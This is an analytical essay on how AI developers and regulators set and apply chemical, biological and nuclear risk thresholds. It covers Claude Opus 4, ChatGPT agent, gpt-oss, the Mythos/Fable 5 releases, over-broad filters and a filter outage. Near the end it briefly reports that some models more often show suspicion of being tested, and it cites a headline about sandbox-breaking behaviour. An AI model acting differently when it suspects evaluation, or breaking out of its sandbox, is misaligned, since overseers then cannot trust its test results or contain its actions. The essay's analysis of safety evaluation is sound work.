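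Koessler and colleagues argue that a risk threshold makes it harder for a company to wait until it has seen the results before deciding what risk is acceptable. But the threshold also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates, and someone has to decide how to weigh deaths against benefits. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to make that choice. Another weakness, shown in the example, is that a capability threshold derived this way depends on a guess about willingness.

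### What the three leading developers have written down

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their thresholds in words. The table gives the definitions from Anthropic (June 2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025).

| Developer | Help for less capable attackers | Help with novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | CB-2: can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon |
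| OpenAI | High: gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process without people |
| Google DeepMind | Uplift level 1: helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | No separate level |

None of these definitions includes a probability, and words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" require a lot of judgement. Google DeepMind's definition comes closest to a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm, but it gives no figure. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so a new model can reach High even if it adds nothing to what other recent models offer. OpenAI's test is therefore closer to a measure of absolute risk than of marginal risk.

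Crossing a capability threshold does not normally stop a release. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the High threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives developers one way to comply. Those who follow it must assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, among other risks. They must also define their own risk levels in advance and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. The European Commission can fine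 a company and, if necessary, order it to restrict or withdraw a model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. One way a model could contribute is by giving expert-level help with a biological or nuclear weapon. The law sets no maximum probability for such harm and gives the state no general power to block a release.

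In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers publish a risk report at least every six months and that an independent evaluator publish a review of it. Anthropic also set out ways for a government agency to block unsafe models. In one version, the agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or a finding by the developer or the evaluator that the risk is significant. This limit would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but the agency could not act if both the developer and the evaluator underestimated the risk.

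### Claude Opus 4

The stronger safeguards that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution in May 2025 show how a developer can act on a result that is not conclusive. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February of that year, gives the main figures from its planning trial:

| | Average score for plans | Compared with internet only (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 points | 2.53 times |
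| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 points | 1.70 times |
| Anthropic's threshold | | 2.8 times |

The best estimate for Opus 4 was below the threshold, but the upper end of its range, 76%, was about three times the control score. For Sonnet 4, the upper end was 2.1 times the control score. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards to Opus 4 but not Sonnet 4. These choices fit a rule that a model needs stronger safeguards unless its whole plausible range is below the threshold. However, Anthropic also considered other tests, and the ranges do not include uncertainty in the control group's score.

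The main weakness is the uncertain link between the score and harm. A plan that scores 63% is not necessarily 2.5 times as likely to work as one that scores 25%, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. Someone who thinks practical skill is the main barrier could reasonably call the safeguards premature. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue instead, in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian extremist who managed complex chemical work to build a bomb. His success shows that some people can overcome the barrier, but not how many. Aum Shinrikyo had far more money and still failed in its attempts at biological weapons.

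Deloitte graded the plans and questioned the model, but Anthropic made the decision. Anthropic has since given the stronger safeguards to every model with similar or greater general ability and saves its expensive trials for weaker models. This is a sensible use of money, because another trial of a stronger model would not change the decision about this threshold. As a result, though, Anthropic was still citing the Opus 4 trial in February 2026 as evidence about Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model.

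### ChatGPT agent and the summer of 2025

Two months after the release of Opus 4, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for its users. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the agent as High in biology. It added systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous answers, and it had outside experts, including the UK AI Security Institute, test them.

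That August, OpenAI treated its main GPT-5 reasoning model the same way. In the same month, Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had reached an alert level, which the company sets below the full threshold to leave time for further tests and safeguards. Within about three months, all three companies had reached the point where they could no longer get clear reassurance from their tests.

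All three companies released their models. They applied a weak form of precaution, in which doubt about a model's ability leads to more safeguards. This takes little extra work for a company that has already built the safeguards, but it makes the release decision depend on how well the safeguards work. The High classification also becomes less informative if every new model receives it, and it does not show whether a model barely reached the threshold or went far beyond it.

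OpenAI needed a different argument when it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, because it could not keep filters on copies that other people ran. Its researchers retrained the larger model to make it as capable as possible in biology, as an attacker might. The retrained model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High, and was at most slightly better than other open-weight models. This was a stronger test than Meta's, which did not include harmful retraining.

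OpenAI's conclusion still depended on its judgement of o3, which had beaten expert virologists on a written test. Comparing each new model with existing open-weight models can also let danger build up over time. If every release were allowed to be 5% more dangerous than the best open model before it, the danger would nearly double after 14 releases, even if no single developer had added much.

### Anthropic's February 2026 risk report

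The February 2026 report, which covers all of Anthropic's models, is probably the most detailed public account of a developer's reasoning. Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons made by individuals or small groups "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons made by better-resourced teams as low, with substantial uncertainty.

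The first rating depends mainly on safeguards. Anthropic assumed that a novice would need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months, so a way around the filters would have to keep working for a long time across many topics. It knew of no public method that did this. It was less confident about attackers who could get what they needed in one session, and it admitted that it had taken longer than it had hoped to fix weaknesses its own testers found.

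The second rating depends mainly on the model's limits. When experts with doctorates used Claude Opus 4.6 to plan the reconstruction of a difficult virus, their plans contained about three times as many critical failures as Anthropic required to rule out the danger. But the model scored 60% on a test of creative biological engineering, compared with 14% for people with doctorates. Anthropic acknowledged that it did not yet have a detailed threat model for novel weapons, so it could not say which of these tests mattered most.

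Anthropic argued that an attack with a novel weapon would require several unlikely events: a well-funded illegal programme, success in developing the weapon, and its use or accidental release. It considered each event plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely. This is a pathway model without numbers, and as is common in such models, the steps may depend on one another. For example, a state prepared to fund such a programme may be more willing than most to use the weapon.

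The report separates marginal from absolute risk but gives the same ratings for both. Anthropic defines absolute risk as the risk if all developers had models and practices like its own. This leaves out the case where other developers have equally capable models and weaker safeguards, and a government would want to know the risk in that case too.

"Very low" also has no stated probability. Anthropic cites Righetti's work as preliminary evidence that AI could materially increase the chance of an attack. On his figures, safeguards that removed 90% of the added risk would still leave about 0.1 percentage points a year, or one extra epidemic every 1,000 years. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, that is about 2,500 expected deaths a year. Some readers would call a one in 1,000 annual chance very low, but others would disagree because of the expected deaths.

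Anthropic then concluded that its work so far passes "a societal cost-benefit test". It argues that developing and selling advanced models lets it do useful things, such as showing that safety measures are practical and informing the world about AI. This implies that Anthropic decided by expected value, but the summary contains no figures for the costs or the benefits. The benefits also depend on what Anthropic's rivals would do without it, which is at least as hard to estimate as the risk.

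In an outside review, METR (2026) assessed the report's section on automated research but not its weapons chapters. It published its original assessment alongside one that anticipated changes to the report. Anthropic had consulted Deloitte and SecureBio about its threat models, which is different from having them check the final rating.

### Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model to the general public as Claude Fable 5, with extra filters, and to vetted users as Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic judged that the model did not cross CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

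The strongest evidence that the model might have crossed the threshold came from an exercise about a crop disease. Six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using AI models. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams, which suggested to Anthropic that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. Graders estimated that the 16 hours of work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

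Six teams are too few to show this convincingly. If the ranking had been random, non-specialists would have taken the top two places one time in five. The exercise also had no group without AI, so it can't show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. The graders estimated the 72.5 days rather than measuring them.

In a separate trial, five teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic concluded that the model was too weak at developing new ideas and recovering from mistakes to replace most world-class experts. But it thought the model could probably speed up expert teams and "materially increase their chances of success".

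These two conclusions are compatible because the CB-2 threshold is based on replacing experts. Suppose a team that already has the experts it needs has a 10% chance of developing a weapon, and AI raises this to 20%. The risk from that team has doubled, although the model has not replaced any experts. This increase could meet a threshold based on risk but might not meet one based on replacing experts.

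Anthropic treated the threshold as only one reason to act, and launched Fable 5 with filters that blocked almost all questions about biology. In February it had not extended its strongest filters to the novel-weapons threat, partly because wide blocking could slow beneficial research. Four months later, with a more capable model, it accepted that risk. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that such decisions fall in a grey area below the threshold. It proposes intermediate levels based on whether a model removes particular bottlenecks. Google DeepMind's alert level is a simpler version of this idea. Intermediate levels would make a company's decisions easier to predict, but they would need evidence about which bottlenecks matter, and Anthropic said in February that it lacked this evidence.

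Anthropic thought that, even with the filters, a highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unrestricted model, for example by stealing its weights. It did not think states were prioritising this. It rated the overall risk from novel weapons as low but higher than for any earlier model. It had also raised its rating of the risk from known weapons since February, from "very low" to "low".

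The US government soon interrupted the release for another reason. Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June after an export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, which links to a notice on Anthropic's launch page. Fable 5 was available again by August. The government could therefore stop a release, but it did so under trade law, which does not require anyone to show whether a model is safe.

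### Who checked the later decisions

Anthropic also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the next version, Mythos 5.1, fell short of CB-2, and it kept the same biological safeguards for Fable 5.1. MCNAIR agreed with the judgement after reading the public evidence, but found the process not thorough enough for more powerful models. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the most important tests, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. MCNAIR also estimated that the human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the resources given to the model, so a low score could partly reflect the model's limited resources.

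MCNAIR's most serious objection was that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, although it had let outsiders check a similar version for other dangers. MCNAIR recommended that an independent group see the unpublished data and be free to publish its own conclusion. Independent review matters more when a decision is close, because a company that wants to release its model could interpret unclear evidence in its own favour without intending to mislead anyone.

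A failure that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 shows why outsiders also need to check the safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological filters did not run on its human feedback platforms, where people rate a model's answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. According to a news report on Webull, Anthropic said it had fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, but was concerned there might be similar gaps elsewhere.

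The gap existed when Anthropic published its February report. The public version described exemptions from the filters for up to 10,000 users at one life sciences company, government users with security clearance, and a few hundred others, but did not mention the much larger group on the feedback platforms. Anthropic had therefore based its risk rating partly on safeguards that were not running everywhere.

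The gap probably did little harm. Even at Righetti's highest rate of willingness, 0.3 per million people per year, a group of 50,000 would produce one attempt every 67 years. Finding no misuse is therefore unsurprising, and it is weak evidence of how serious such a gap would be if it affected millions of people. It is more worrying that the filters were off for eleven months. Tests of how well a filter resists attack would not have revealed that it was off.

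### What over-blocking cost

Anthropic released Fable 5 with filters that blocked nearly all biology, knowing they would frustrate biologists. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay the public release by weeks or months while the company built more precise filters. The broad filters let people outside biology use the model in the meantime. Because Anthropic kept the weights on its own servers, it could relax the filters later.

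The filters affected far more people than just professional researchers, because questions about a symptom, a laboratory result or a school biology topic could trigger them. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of blocked questions "sometimes comically" broad. In Anthropic's own apps, a less capable Claude model answered the blocked questions, but developers who had built Fable 5 into their own software received only a refusal unless they had set up an alternative.

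Anthropic has since relaxed the filters twice. In August 2026 it reported about 85% fewer biology blocks in its tests. In November, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported a further fall of about 40% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. If the two figures can be combined, about 9% of the original blocks remained (0.15 × 0.6).

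That 9% matters most to scientists. In August the model still would not help with virology, toxicology or molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that professionals could not use it for biology or drug development. In November it still blocked most biology research tasks. Harmful and useful work can be hard to tell apart. Researchers who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from work on snake venom.

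Scientists can apply for access to a less restricted model through a vetting programme. This eases the burden on those who qualify, but applying takes time and might favour large organisations. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports on another approach in Britain, where a new AI Biosecurity Lab will use AI for medical research and to help prevent weapons development. Its funding includes £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

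Nobody has published an estimate of how much research the filters delayed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the original breadth was justified. The earlier release example shows what they would need to know. Suppose a wider filter removed 95% of the added risk instead of 90%, but cost another 500 lives a year in delayed medicine. With 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, it would be worthwhile only if the unprotected model added more than 0.4% to the yearly chance of one:

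500 / (2,500,000 × 0.05) = 0.4%

A developer would need to measure both the useful work that a filter blocks and the dangerous work that it misses. Anthropic has published how much blocks fell, and says that the August filter still generally catches dangerous requests and that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as strong as Fable 5.1's. It has not published a comparable figure for dangerous requests that get through. If that number has stayed the same, relaxing the filters had no downside, and the early blocks occurred because the model was released before better filters were ready.

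Evidence from actual use is limited. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes only one misuse case involving Fable or Mythos models, which concerned copying a model's abilities. This is mildly encouraging, but Fable 5 was available for only part of the period covered.

### The end of 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Fable 5.2 still passes blocked biology questions to the older Opus 5, even though Opus 5.5 is available. Anthropic may want the model that receives these questions to be weaker in biology, which would make the choice of model a safeguard too.

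Outside testing of Mythos 5.2 appears broader than the testing MCNAIR found for its predecessor. Help Net Security names the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design as testers of the underlying model. Frontier Design had run the crop disease exercise for Mythos 5, so its tests of the newer model may have included biology. However, suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the outputs of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 than in those of other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. It could also weaken the evidence from a low score.

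At the end of November, Anthropic postponed the start of pre-training for its next generation of models from that month to January 2027. Pre-training is the first main stage of building a model. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* instead describes the decision as a delay of at least six weeks to the release. Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the postponement and that Anthropic wanted to improve the protection of its model weights and its standards for making models behave as intended. He also said the postponement could last longer if progress was too slow.

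Better protection of the weights would address the danger of state theft that Anthropic had described in June. Acting before training also avoids leaving the decision until release, when the company has already spent the money and customers are waiting. But a delay reduces risk only if the company uses the time to fix something, and Anthropic would still judge for itself whether it had done enough.

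### Nuclear misuse

Developers have made far fewer public decisions about nuclear risks than about biological ones. The clearest example is a filter that Anthropic announced in August 2025 and built with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. The agency cannot publish what it knows about which questions are worrying, and Anthropic could not simply hand over its users' conversations. The agency therefore gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, and Anthropic developed and tested the filter on artificial conversations.

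In that test, the filter caught 94.8% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. A result of zero should be treated as cautiously as a record with no attacks. If the test had included 150 harmless conversations, for example, the true rate of false alarms could still have been as high as 2%. At that rate, a million harmless conversations about nuclear energy, medicine or history would produce 20,000 false alarms. Real conversations may also be harder to classify than artificial ones.

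The filter is a reasonable precaution because it can be narrow, and most people who ask about nuclear power do not need information about weapons. But the main barrier to nuclear terrorism is obtaining nuclear material, so even a perfect filter would probably reduce the total risk less than improving security at a badly guarded site would.

The companies' frameworks also give nuclear risks less attention than biological ones. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, put chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats in one category with defined risk levels. The 2025 version moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of research topics, for which no threshold triggers safeguards before a release. OpenAI said it might strengthen protections in consultation with the US government, and mentioned the difficulty of handling classified information. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 cover only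 chemical and biological weapons, although its usage policy prohibits nuclear misuse too. Google DeepMind still includes all four kinds of weapon in one threshold.

Putting biology first makes sense if the aim is to prevent as many deaths from AI as possible. But a developer that sets no nuclear or radiological threshold has not said in advance what result in those areas would change its decision. OpenAI's 2025 framework would not have required any safeguard in response to the radiological uplift that led Amazon to change its model.
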